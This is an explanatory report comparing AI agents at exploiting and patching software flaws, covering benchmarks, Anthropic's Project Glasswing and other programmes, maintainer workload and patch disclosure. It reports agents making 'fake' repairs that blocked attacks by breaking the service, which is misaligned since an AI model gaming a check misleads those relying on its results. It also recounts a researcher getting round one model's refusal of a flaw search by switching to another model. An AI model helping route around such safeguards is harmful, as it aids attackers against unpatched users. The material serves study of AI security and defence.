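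In the 2016 scoring, a small loss of service reduced a machine's points slightly, and an intrusion halved them. Here, a team that fixed a flaw and kept 171 of its 200 availability points failed the second definition, but the 2016 formula would have deducted only about 15%. A similar rule applied to all 46 teams gives those that patched an average of 63% of the maximum defensive score, and those that did not patch 74%. This resembles the 2016 final, in which most machines lost points by patching, but it does not prove that patching did harm, because the flaws that defenders could find were probably also the easiest to attack.

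Access was also unequal, since defenders had full control of their own machine while attackers received only the rival's network address. People sometimes stepped in to redirect the agents. The researchers urge defenders to adopt the agent software they tested, and some of them work for Alias Robotics, the company that makes it.

Availability matters more with some ways of stopping attacks than with others. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated real repairs from "fake" ones that blocked an attack by breaking the service. They tested agents on ten flaws in one pharmacy-management application. When agents simply cooperated on finding and fixing flaws, fake repairs raised the apparent defence rate by as much as 60 percentage points. When an attacking agent and a repairing agent took turns, and the repairer received each attack report, they fixed nine of the ten flaws within five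 rounds and broke nothing. The researchers credit the precise reports, which gave the repairing agent less reason to make sweeping changes. One application is too few to establish how often this would work.

### Newer models in direct competition

In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues argued that AI agents had effectively solved puzzle-style hacking contests, in which nobody defends the target, and that organisers should switch to attack-and-defence contests. A much larger attack-and-defence experiment, CyberArena, followed in 2026. Researchers from several institutions, including UC Berkeley, ran 466 matches between 12 combinations of model and agent software, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始*, 2026).

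A CyberArena match has three 20-minute rounds, and patches stay in place from one round to the next. Of the 40 challenges, 14 come from human contests and 26 from publicly known flaws in open-source software. The score gives equal weight to capturing the rival's flag, protecting one's own and keeping the service working. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.8, but a second ranking method reversed their order. The difference between them was not statistically significant.

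Defenders in the matches reduced the attack rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 had all solved the same 30 challenges working alone on undefended targets. In competition, their third-round capture rates on those challenges were 52%, 37% and 35%. Part of the drop came from patches that stopped previously successful attacks, and some may have come from having to defend at the same time.

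Speed mattered as much as skill in some matches. GPT-5.6 Sol's median time to its first patch was 2.3 minutes, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the others. In one match, it captured Opus 4.8's flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service half a minute later. Opus 4.8 had found the same flaw and two variants of it, but waited so that it could install all three fixes together. It installed them at 18.9 minutes.

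The overall scores rank agents against one another, so they cannot settle whether attack or repair is easier. If every agent became better at attacking, the ranking might stay the same. The head-to-head matches in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), reported as wins, ties and losses, have the same limitation. In CyberArena, attack and defence ability were strongly correlated (r = 0.85), so the agents most useful to patchers also tend to be the most useful to attackers.

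### A closer match

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more even by giving attacking and repairing agents the same crash information about the same 209 publicly known memory flaws. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the flaw's visible effects, and a repair succeeded if the patched program built and no longer showed those effects.

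| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 | −18.0 to −5.0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 | −38.0 to −6.8 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 | −1.8 to +15.1 |

Only GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair than at attack, and that difference could be due to chance. Its results appear to favour the patcher because it managed 40 fewer attacks than GPT-5.5, which also fixed three more flaws.

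The results varied with the kind of flaw. On 20 flaws in which a program kept using memory it had already released, Opus 4.7 succeeded at every attack but only 11 repairs. The gap was much smaller on the 30 flaws that involved writing outside a buffer, as in the caption example, where it succeeded at 23 attacks and 18 repairs.

Both tests were lenient. An attacker did not have to take control of a computer, and a repair did not have to preserve the program's features. Since many patches that stop a crash are wrong in other ways, a stricter test would probably have lowered the repair counts.

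Heldt and colleagues required working features in a second set of tests, on five software environments with no public solutions. Most of the flaws were real ones that the researchers had found or investigated. The agents received partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score across seven systems was higher for repair in two environments and for attack in three. The widest gap was between 0.60 for attack and 0.08 for repair. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar repair scores, 0.22 and 0.23, but very different attack scores, 0.60 and 0.13. Claude Opus 5 therefore seems to favour attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol patchers, although they were about equally good at repair.

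Repair led by 0.60 and 0.20 in two further environments, which had flaws in cryptography. The researchers chose all these environments because they had the expertise to check the results, so each side's number of wins does not show which would lead on software in general.

### When the attacker sees the patch

In another part of the study, Heldt and colleagues let an attacker read each patch and try again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. However, the attacker also won if the patch did not build or broke a feature, even when no attack got through. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail, so they could not report how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks.

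In a separate count of attacks alone, at least one other attack worked in 92 of the 524 test intervals (18%) in which the original attack no longer did. These intervals include unfinished repairs, and the count covers only attacks the researchers tried. The 98% and 18% failure rates measure different things, and neither is an estimate of how often a finished patch would fail.

A patch can also help attackers target users who have not installed it. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested whether agents could exploit real flaws in compiled programs without a description of the flaw. On 20 matched tasks, giving the agent the patched version to compare with the vulnerable one raised its successes from two (10%) to five (25%). These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but only the information given to the agent changed.

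### Whether the two rates can be compared

The three studies that report separate rates for attack and repair gave the two sides different tasks.

| Study | What the attacker received | What the patcher received | Successful attack | Successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BountyBench*, Exploit and Patch | A description of the flaw, a goal and any details needed to reach it | A description of the flaw | Achieves the stated result | Stops one prepared attack and passes the checks |
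| Balassone and colleagues | A network address | Full control of the machine | Gets into the rival's machine | Fixes at least one flaw |
| Heldt and colleagues, 209 public flaws | Crash information | The same crash information | Reproduces the flaw's effects | Builds and removes those effects |

Attack and defence success rates depend on the design of the test as well as on the model. In the first study, giving Codex with o3 a description of the flaw raised its attack success rate from 12.5% to 47.5%. In the second, stricter definitions of a successful defence lowered the defence rate from 54% to 15%. Changes this large can reverse which side appears to be ahead, so subtracting an attack rate in one study from a patch rate in another is meaningless.

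Giving both tasks the same flaws and information removes much of the problem, but the tasks still have no common scale of difficulty. Heldt and colleagues caution against treating a difference in their task scores as a calibrated measure of advantage. Stopping 60% of attacks does not require the same skill as carrying out 60% of them.

The difference between the rates also does not show how many flaws an attacker can exploit and the patcher cannot fix, which is the number that matters most to a user. For GPT-5.5, the totals put that number between 23 and 31 of the 209 flaws. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it could be anywhere from zero to 34, depending on how many of its 34 failed repairs were for flaws it could exploit. GPT-5.3-Codex might therefore have left more flaws open to attack than GPT-5.5, even though it seemed to favour repair and GPT-5.5 seemed to favour attack. The same problem of overlap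 made separate discovery rates insufficient in the theoretical model.

A fair experiment would give attack and repair the same flaws, models, tools and starting information, with equal time, money and numbers of attempts, and would count refusals separately. *CWE-bench* already provides the repair half of such a test. Its 250 tasks give an agent some code and a description of the possible threats, but not the kind of flaw, its location or how many places need fixing. An attacking agent could start with the same material.

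The experiments would need comparably strict standards for attack and repair. An attack should work on a running system with its ordinary protections switched on. A patch should withstand new attacks by someone who has read it, and should pass tests of the program's features that the patching agent has not seen. Researchers would also have to record whether the attack and the patch succeeded for every flaw, since they could not tell from the total number of each how many exploitable flaws remain.

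Experiments should keep some inequalities between attackers and defenders because they exist outside the laboratory. Defenders often have access that attackers lack, and attackers may need only one flaw in a program that contains dozens. Researchers could vary these conditions one at a time to measure how much each affects the result. They could then report, for each program as a whole, whether the attacker still had a way in when time ran out.

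## The systems and their successors on live open-source projects

A patch succeeds in a laboratory if it passes a test, but on a live open-source project its success depends on a maintainer, who may reject a sound patch, rewrite it or never find time to read it. Systems from both contests have since worked on live projects, and in 2026 much larger AI programmes began reporting flaws to maintainers.

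### The machines of 2016

ForAllSecure, the company behind Mayhem, turned its machine into a commercial testing service. Unlike the contest machine, the early service mostly pointed out problems for human experts to fix. The US government was an early customer, and in 2020 the Department of Defense agreed to a contract worth up to $45 million to use Mayhem across the military. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, bought the business in November 2025.

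Shellphish published the code of Mechanical Phish. The most lasting part was angr, the toolkit that handled its symbolic execution. Many researchers still use angr to analyse compiled programs.

### Seven published systems, tied to a vanished cloud

The 2025 finalists also published their code, as the rules required. In *OSS-CRS* (March 2026), Chin, Kim and colleagues examined all seven systems and concluded that they remained largely unusable outside the teams that built them. The researchers work at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, and one of them, Taesoo Kim, led Team Atlanta.

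The main obstacle was that every system was built for the contest's Azure cloud environment, which no longer exists. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it relied on Azure to add machines while it ran. Each team had also written its own version of the same supporting services, such as tracking language-model costs and rebuilding patched programs. Someone would have to update all seven versions as the cloud and model companies changed their products. Researchers also couldn't easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent, because the components of each system depended too closely on one another.

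According to the researchers' own comparison, Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had standalone versions by then, and Artiphishell had a guide to running it locally. Atlantis, BugBuster and Lacrosse had neither, but "largely unusable" is still a little strong as a description of the whole group.

Chin and colleagues built a platform, also called OSS-CRS, that runs such systems on one ordinary machine, caps their spending and lets them share inputs, proofs and patches. They then moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding parts onto it. Moving the part for Java took about one working day, the part for C more than four, and the part for both languages about three. The search methods hardly changed. The researchers left out symbolic execution, which had caused compatibility problems and had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

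The researchers ran the ported system on eight open-source projects of between 3,000 and nearly two million lines. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. Each project received at most 24 hours on 16 processor cores, or 384 core-hours, and $50 of language-model use. That computing time was about 2% of what Atlantis had planned to use on each contest challenge, so the methods can find real flaws with modest resources. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Atlantis, because the researchers did not report what an ordinary fuzzer would have found in the same projects.

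The system also generated patches and checked them against the proofs and the projects' tests. The researchers read every patch before sending it on. At the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three of the ten bugs, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded to the other six reports.

When DARPA and ARPA-H announced the winners, they tried to encourage this kind of use by setting aside a further $1.4 million for teams that got their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure. The clearest records of later use come from the teams themselves. FuzzingBrain keeps a public list of the flaws it has reported to live projects, with a count of fixes for many of them.

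| Project | Flaws reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| JSON-Java | 3 | 3 |
| OpenLDAP | 2 | 2 |
| ImageMagick | 2 | 2 |
| simdutf | 1 | 1 |
| Mongoose | 3 | 2 |
| BlueZ | 5 | 0 |

Maintainers had fixed ten of the 16 flaws in these six projects. They had fixed none in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, and nearly all of those in the other five. The same team reported every flaw, so this small sample suggests that whether a flaw gets fixed depends a good deal on who receives the report.

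Team Atlanta's work had the largest commercial influence after the contest. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), several team members joined the company to build a vulnerability-finding system codenamed MDASH. Kim became a vice-president there and, according to a Microsoft interview with him, leads a laboratory called FORGE.

### What the contest supplied

The contest organisers did a lot of work that somebody else has to do on a live project, starting with making sure that every program would build. Chin and colleagues found that the systems had relied on these working builds more than their makers realised. The systems depended on particular tool versions and folder layouts that other projects often didn't use.

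The organisers also supplied harnesses. OSS-CRS works only on projects that follow the format of Google's OSS-Fuzz, which covers more than 1,000 projects and requires at least one harness for each. The volunteers behind the photograph library would have to write a harness for their caption reader, or find someone to do it, before Atlantis could look for the overflow.

The contest measured success by whether a program crashed, but many serious flaws don't cause a crash. In 2026 Anthropic's models found that wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections, could accept forged certificates, which would let an attacker impersonate any website or server. The program runs normally while this happens. Proving such a flaw requires knowing what the program should have refused, which no sanitizer can determine.

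In the contests, the organisers decided what counted as a flaw. They had planted most of the flaws themselves, so a system that triggered one was right by definition. The maintainers of a live project can accept that a bug is real and still decline to fix it, perhaps because an attacker could never reach the code or because they never promised that the software would be safe when used that way.

### Project Glasswing

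The largest programme with detailed public counts is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported roughly 50 initial partners and announced about 150 more in June. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own code.

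Anthropic also searches open-source projects for flaws itself. Its models produce candidates, which are suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the candidates, decide whether they are real and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for each stage.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
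| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by that firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after such a review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls this human review the bottleneck. Some confirmed flaws have not yet been reported because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, whose maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws.

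That percentage has risen from 6% on 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a message on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026). But the number of reported flaws without a patch also grew, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers were fixing flaws faster than before, though not nearly as fast as Anthropic was reporting them. Many of the reports in the November count were recent, so 12% probably understates the share of flaws that maintainers will eventually fix.

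In June, Schneier (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches, found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once the details become public, anyone can check them against the fingerprint, so Anthropic cannot rewrite a finding unnoticed. Until then, outsiders cannot judge whether the flaw is real or serious.

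VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than two months earlier, against nearly 12,000 new findings over the same period. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this count with Anthropic's own figures and found that both it and a higher count of 629 came from the company. The ledger marks 217 findings as fixed, while the 629 are findings for which a fix has appeared, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repair, though it may include some fixes that maintainers made for other reasons, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a patched flaw as one for which a patch landed after the report.

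VulnCheck also took about 1,650 findings marked as duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic's ledger defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates are still a problem because many had already gone to maintainers as separate reports. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering them.

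VulnCheck also observed that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and treated this as evidence that the flaws were not very dangerous. But exploitation would also be low if maintainers had patched the flaws before attackers learned of them, so the figure does not establish how dangerous they were. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs a small AI search for vulnerabilities, so both have a commercial or professional interest in the comparison.

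### How many of the confirmed flaws are real

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look most severe, so the reviewed ones were not a random sample. The confirmed findings also include bugs that had already been reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

The results were very different for curl, the file-transfer program. VulnCheck reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, examined five findings from Mythos in May. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Cornelißen adds that the vulnerability was of low severity and that establishing this took hours of checking. Curl's developers had assessed 25 of a later batch of 34 reports. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six (24%) as low-severity vulnerabilities.

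Part of the difference between 94% and 24% comes from who did the checking. The later batch came from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic opened in October. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), projects that sign up receive the models' reports without human review, and the service suits projects that already keep up with their verified reports of serious flaws. The firms and curl's developers also judged reports differently. A firm checks whether it can reproduce a bug and whether the bug looks like a security flaw, while curl's developers know how people use the program and what it promises. They have also fixed many of its easier flaws over the years, so curl's rate is probably lower than a typical project's.

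Severity ratings show a similar disagreement. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. A maintainer who sorted findings by Claude's ratings would learn very little about where to begin.

### Patch the Planet, MDASH and Athena

OpenAI followed Glasswing with Daybreak, a programme that applies its own models to finding and fixing flaws. OpenAI also backs Patch the Planet, which works directly with open-source projects. According to Trail of Bits, Patch the Planet has filed 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of them, and fixes for another 213 await a decision. The remaining 1,357 are grouped together as "reported + confirmed", so readers cannot tell from the total how many bugs maintainers have agreed are real. The total also includes reports closed after a first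 look.

Such totals need care because a project with one recurring mistake can produce far more reports than a project with a few unrelated and more dangerous ones. A large share of the entries on the list concern Scapy, a tool for creating and reading network traffic. Dozens of them describe the same kind of failure, in which one malformed packet stops Scapy from recording the rest, although each entry names a different protocol and may need its own correction.

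GitHub and Microsoft took a slower approach with MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. A report by 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet, explains the process:

1. A Microsoft security model scans the project.
2. GitHub's security team removes the duplicates.
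3. Seven researchers from FORGE check by hand that each problem is real and work out a specific fix.
4. The maintainers receive a private report with the suggested fix.

The manual checks took about two days per project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes were in official releases. The six projects included ImageMagick, which edits pictures, and Netty, a networking library for Java.

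Athena is a coalition of about two dozen companies led by Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software. It collects reports from many sources, removes duplicates and sends maintainers the rest in batches. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reported that by late June Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects. These figures are not enough to calculate the share of flaws repaired, because many of the findings may have been duplicates or false alarms and one patch can fix several flaws. They also do not show how many patches the maintainers accepted.

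The table separates the stages as far as the published counts allow. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Programme | Raw findings | Confirmed before reporting | Reported to maintainers | Patches written | Flaws fixed by the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, open-source part | 37,966 | 6,009 | 5,087 | — | 629 (12% of reports) |
| Patch the Planet | — | — | 2,036 | At least 679 | 466 (23%) |
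| MDASH pilot | Thousands | 99 | 99 | A suggested fix for each | 55 (56%) |
| Athena | Over 20,000 | — | — | Over 2,000 | — |
| Atlantis on OSS-CRS | — | 10 | 10 | Up to 10 | 3 (30%) |

Headlines about any of these programmes can therefore differ by a factor of 60, depending on which column they use. Glasswing, for example, has found 37,966 flaws, of which 629 have been fixed.

The last column matters most for who gains from automation. In the earlier worked example, better shared tools never helped the patcher if half or fewer of its finds led to a correct fix that users installed in time. Glasswing's open-source work is so far well below half. MDASH is just above half if we count fixes in the code, but at 14% if we count fixes in a release. All these shares should rise as maintainers work through their queues, but an attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws before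 maintainers fix them.

Companies that repair their own software seem to move faster. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox are another example. These companies employ engineers who know the code and can change it without outside permission. Because the examples come from Anthropic and its partners, who were reporting successes, they show what a well-staffed company can do but are weak evidence about the average one.

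### The maintainers' complaint

Maintainers objected to AI reports well before Glasswing, at first because so many were worthless. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, recounts that Stenberg permanently closed curl's bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of poor AI-written reports. With language models, it took very little effort to submit something that looked like a real flaw, but the developers still had to read each report to discover that it was wrong.

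FFmpeg's maintainers, whose software for converting audio and video is used in many other products, had a different complaint. Google had sent them bug reports without patches. They accepted that the bugs were real but called the reports "CVE slop", after the catalogue that gives security flaws official numbers. They objected that a very rich company had automated finding bugs, which brings credit, and left volunteers to fix them.

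By the spring of 2026, the second complaint had become more common than the first. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of OpenSSF, told Poireault that maintainers were facing more genuine flaws than they could handle. Stenberg had also come to see the value of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the same shift and links it to better models. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models' success rate rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

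Better reports still take time to read. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, told Poireault that reports and enquiries to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. An ImageMagick maintainer estimated that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report. At that rate, OpenSSL's monthly reading time would have risen from at most nine hours to between 35 and 70, not counting the time needed to write fixes.

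Most of the delay probably comes after a maintainer has read a report, when they have to decide how to change the code, check that nothing else breaks and prepare a release. Glasswing's 5,087 reports average seven or eight per project, which one person could read in a day, although some projects received hundreds and reports arrive from other sources too. A Netty maintainer in the MDASH pilot likewise said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

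Cornelißen reports that since 26 October 2026, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of an "avalanche" of submissions. This saves the developers the work of handling each report in secret, but it also lets attackers read about these flaws as soon as the developers can.

### Whether a proof and a patch lighten the load

Chin and colleagues reply that both complaints arise because the automation stops too early, and that a cyber reasoning system would send a proof and a tested patch with each report. The proof would have spared curl many of its false alarms, since maintainers could have left any report without a working input until last. FFmpeg's maintainers already knew that the bugs were real and wanted the repairs, so the patch would have helped them but the proof would not.

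There is some evidence that well-prepared reports fare better. The ImageMagick maintainer said that verified reports with suggested fixes had made the work much more efficient. GitHub (2023) found that maintainers had fixed 96% of the flaws reported by its security laboratory, whose staff check their findings and help with repairs, compared with an average of 80% across its advisory database. Cornelißen's own project checked each of 120 AI findings before reporting them to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the findings.

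None of these comparisons is a controlled test. The six projects in the MDASH pilot had received money from GitHub to improve their security, and their maintainers had reason to give the reports prompt attention. GitHub's 96% comes from a time when there were far fewer reports, and Cornelißen's project is small and reports its own results. The pattern fits the idea that checking helps, but it would also appear if careful reporters chose more responsive projects.

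The maintainer also has to read an attached patch as critically as any other contribution from a stranger, because a patch can pass every existing test and still be wrong. Even correct machine-written patches add to a growing number of contributions to review. Olson (2026), a maintainer of the database Valkey, reports in *Security Learnings from the Open Source Front Line* that individual changes rose 55% in the project's last six-month release cycle while the volume of incoming code rose 500%.

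A patch saves time mainly if someone trustworthy has reviewed it first. In the MDASH pilot, the seven researchers did this review, and their time limited the number of reports to 99. At two days per project, the work took about 12 days. Each researcher therefore handled about eight reports a day if one worked on each project, or little more than one a day if all seven did. At either rate, a team of this size could not have checked all of Glasswing's candidates in the seven months the programme had been running.

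Several groups are trying to provide more people and money. Poireault counts at least five industry coalitions announced within about two months, including Athena and Akrites. The Linux Foundation uses Akrites to offer projects a shared team for responding to security incidents. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, which is meant to become a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Chainguard's head of security told Poireault that banks had used advanced models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix, so the shortage of repair capacity extends beyond volunteers.

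Much of the support comes as model credits, which do not directly address this shortage. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund of $35 million in credits for its models. Donations can pay a maintainer's salary, whereas credits can pay for searching code and for drafting and testing patches, which a person still has to approve.

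Maintainers may soon have less time to do so. Anthropic plans to apply a 30-day disclosure period to high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The technical details of such a flaw could then become public before a maintainer gets to the report.

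## From a finished patch to a protected user

Neither contest tested how a patch reaches the people who need it. In 2016 a machine installed its own patch after taking the program offline for one round, and in 2025 the organisers scored each patch but nobody installed it. With ordinary software, maintainers, distributors and users all have to act before a finished patch protects anyone, and attackers can read it in the meantime.

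### Two flaws from report to release

In security, an embargo is the period in which maintainers keep a reported flaw secret. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) lists, in order, the steps that end it: add the fix to the code, release a new version, publish a security advisory and announce it. Distributors such as Debian, which supply collections of Linux software, then package the new version, and users install it.

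Two flaws in the programming language PHP, together called PHP2Shell, show how long this can take. They let an outsider run code on a web server, and PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. According to a timeline from the security team Wiz Research, reproduced in Willison (2026), Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August 2026 with its own tool and two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within two days it had confirmed that an attack worked against the popular website programs Drupal and WordPress, and it reported its findings on 24 August. PHP's security team acknowledged them four weeks later, began work on a fix, and released it on 21 October, 58 days after the report. Nearly half of that time passed before work on the fix began, and writing the patch faster would not have shortened that part of the delay.

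The embargo failed shortly before it was due to end. On 20 October someone posted the flaws' official catalogue numbers on a forum, and PHP brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif, another security firm that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its attack. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the European Union's computer emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to warn organisations to prepare for a patch they could not yet install.

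Smaller projects can move faster. Cohttp, a library that handles web requests for programs written in the language OCaml, was supposed to keep visitors inside one folder of a website. But it checked the requested address before decoding it, so encoded characters could hide an instruction to leave the folder. OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the private report to 11 August, the publication of a proposed fix to 14 August and the release to 20 August. The fix was therefore public for six days before users had a release to install.

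The release did not reach everyone at once either. OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) shows that the flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of security flaws, appeared nine days after the release. Debian's page for the flaw, also titled *CVE-2026-82481*, still listed all of Debian's versions of the library as vulnerable.

A missing catalogue entry matters because many security tools use entry numbers to alert owners to programs that need updating. The file-transfer program rclone gets its numbers from GitHub. Its maintainer said in August that GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign a number, up from two or three days (quoted in Willison, 2026), so the project releases fixes with the number marked as pending.

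### The wait for installation

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations have good reason to fix these first. They fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that the median time to patch grew by 11 days.

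Moody's, the credit-rating company, put the median time to patch a known exploited flaw at 87 days, or more than 12 weeks (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The model by Landolt and colleagues allowed about nine weeks for everyone to install a patch, which was probably optimistic.

Some systems never receive a patch. PHP's developers fixed versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that versions 8.1 and older get no official fix. *PHP Core RCE Zero Day CVE-2026-109618/109619 Critical Fix* (Webb, 2026) estimated that about 884,000 machines were running these older versions, though Webb writes for a company that sells vulnerability management. The machines' owners can upgrade to a supported version, but this may break old websites.

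PHP also runs inside equipment that few people think of as web servers. Sanabria, a security commentator, lists 12-year-old home routers, network storage and Cisco appliances. Owners usually cannot update PHP separately and must wait for the manufacturer to update all of the device's software, which may never happen. Sanabria considers these devices low risk as long as untrusted networks cannot reach them.

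The problem is worse for medical scanners and factory controllers. A hospital or plant usually depends on the manufacturer for a tested update and has to stop using the machine while someone installs it. The 87-day delay for organisations' computers in general therefore probably understates how long these machines stay vulnerable.

Installing a patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the year's investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes malware on routers and similar devices that routinely survives clean-up and restarts. Some of these intruders stayed for nearly 400 days.

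### What a patch gives away

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. In the photograph library, for example, anyone who compared the old caption buffer with the new 256-byte one would see that a caption longer than 64 bytes overflows the old version.

In 2008 David Brumley, who later led the team behind Mayhem, and three colleagues showed that a computer could do much of this work. Their paper, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, described a method that compared the old and new versions of a program, found the checks the patch added and looked for inputs that would fail them. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs. The method did not work on every patch, but the researchers thought it practical enough that they worried about how Microsoft distributed updates. Windows Update delivered patches to different computers at different times, so whoever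 received a patch early could attack computers that did not have it yet.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, argued in August 2026 that AI agents have made the problem worse, because an attacker may no longer need the patch. An embargo protects users only if outsiders learn too little to find the flaw. But open-source developers often discuss and test fixes in public, and news of a flaw can spread before its details do. A vague hint used to be less useful because a skilled person still had to spend days reading code. An agent can do that reading cheaply, so a hint may now be enough to find the flaw.

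*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that an attacker could have exploited a flaw, apparently the one in cohttp, "well before the public patch was available". Madhavapeddy had two pieces of evidence for this. About ten minutes after developers shared the fix for discussion, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests that tested for that kind of flaw. Madhavapeddy then gave AI agents a rough idea of the problem, and they found it. Claude Fable refused to do the search, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. One model's refusal therefore gives little protection when another model will do the search.

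The website requests are weaker evidence than the experiment with agents, because automated scanners constantly try this kind of attack on websites and the timing could be a coincidence. But the experiment was a single success on a small library, and the flaw was of a familiar kind that is easy to describe.

The PHP leak tested the argument on a harder target. The forum post gave only the catalogue numbers, a severity score and the range of affected versions, little more than a rumour would. Calif's video added a few details. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest attack attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak, and reports mass activity soon after the patches came out. But in the following week Sanabria thought that none of the publicly available exploits worked, so a hint may help someone find a flaw without making it easy to exploit.

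InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy's answer is to patch and release faster. This would shorten the period in which attackers know more than users, though laboratory tests suggest that a hurried patch might be wrong. Public disclosure doesn't guarantee a quick fix either. Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October patches, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the developers were still preparing its fix on 19 November.

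### How soon attacks begin

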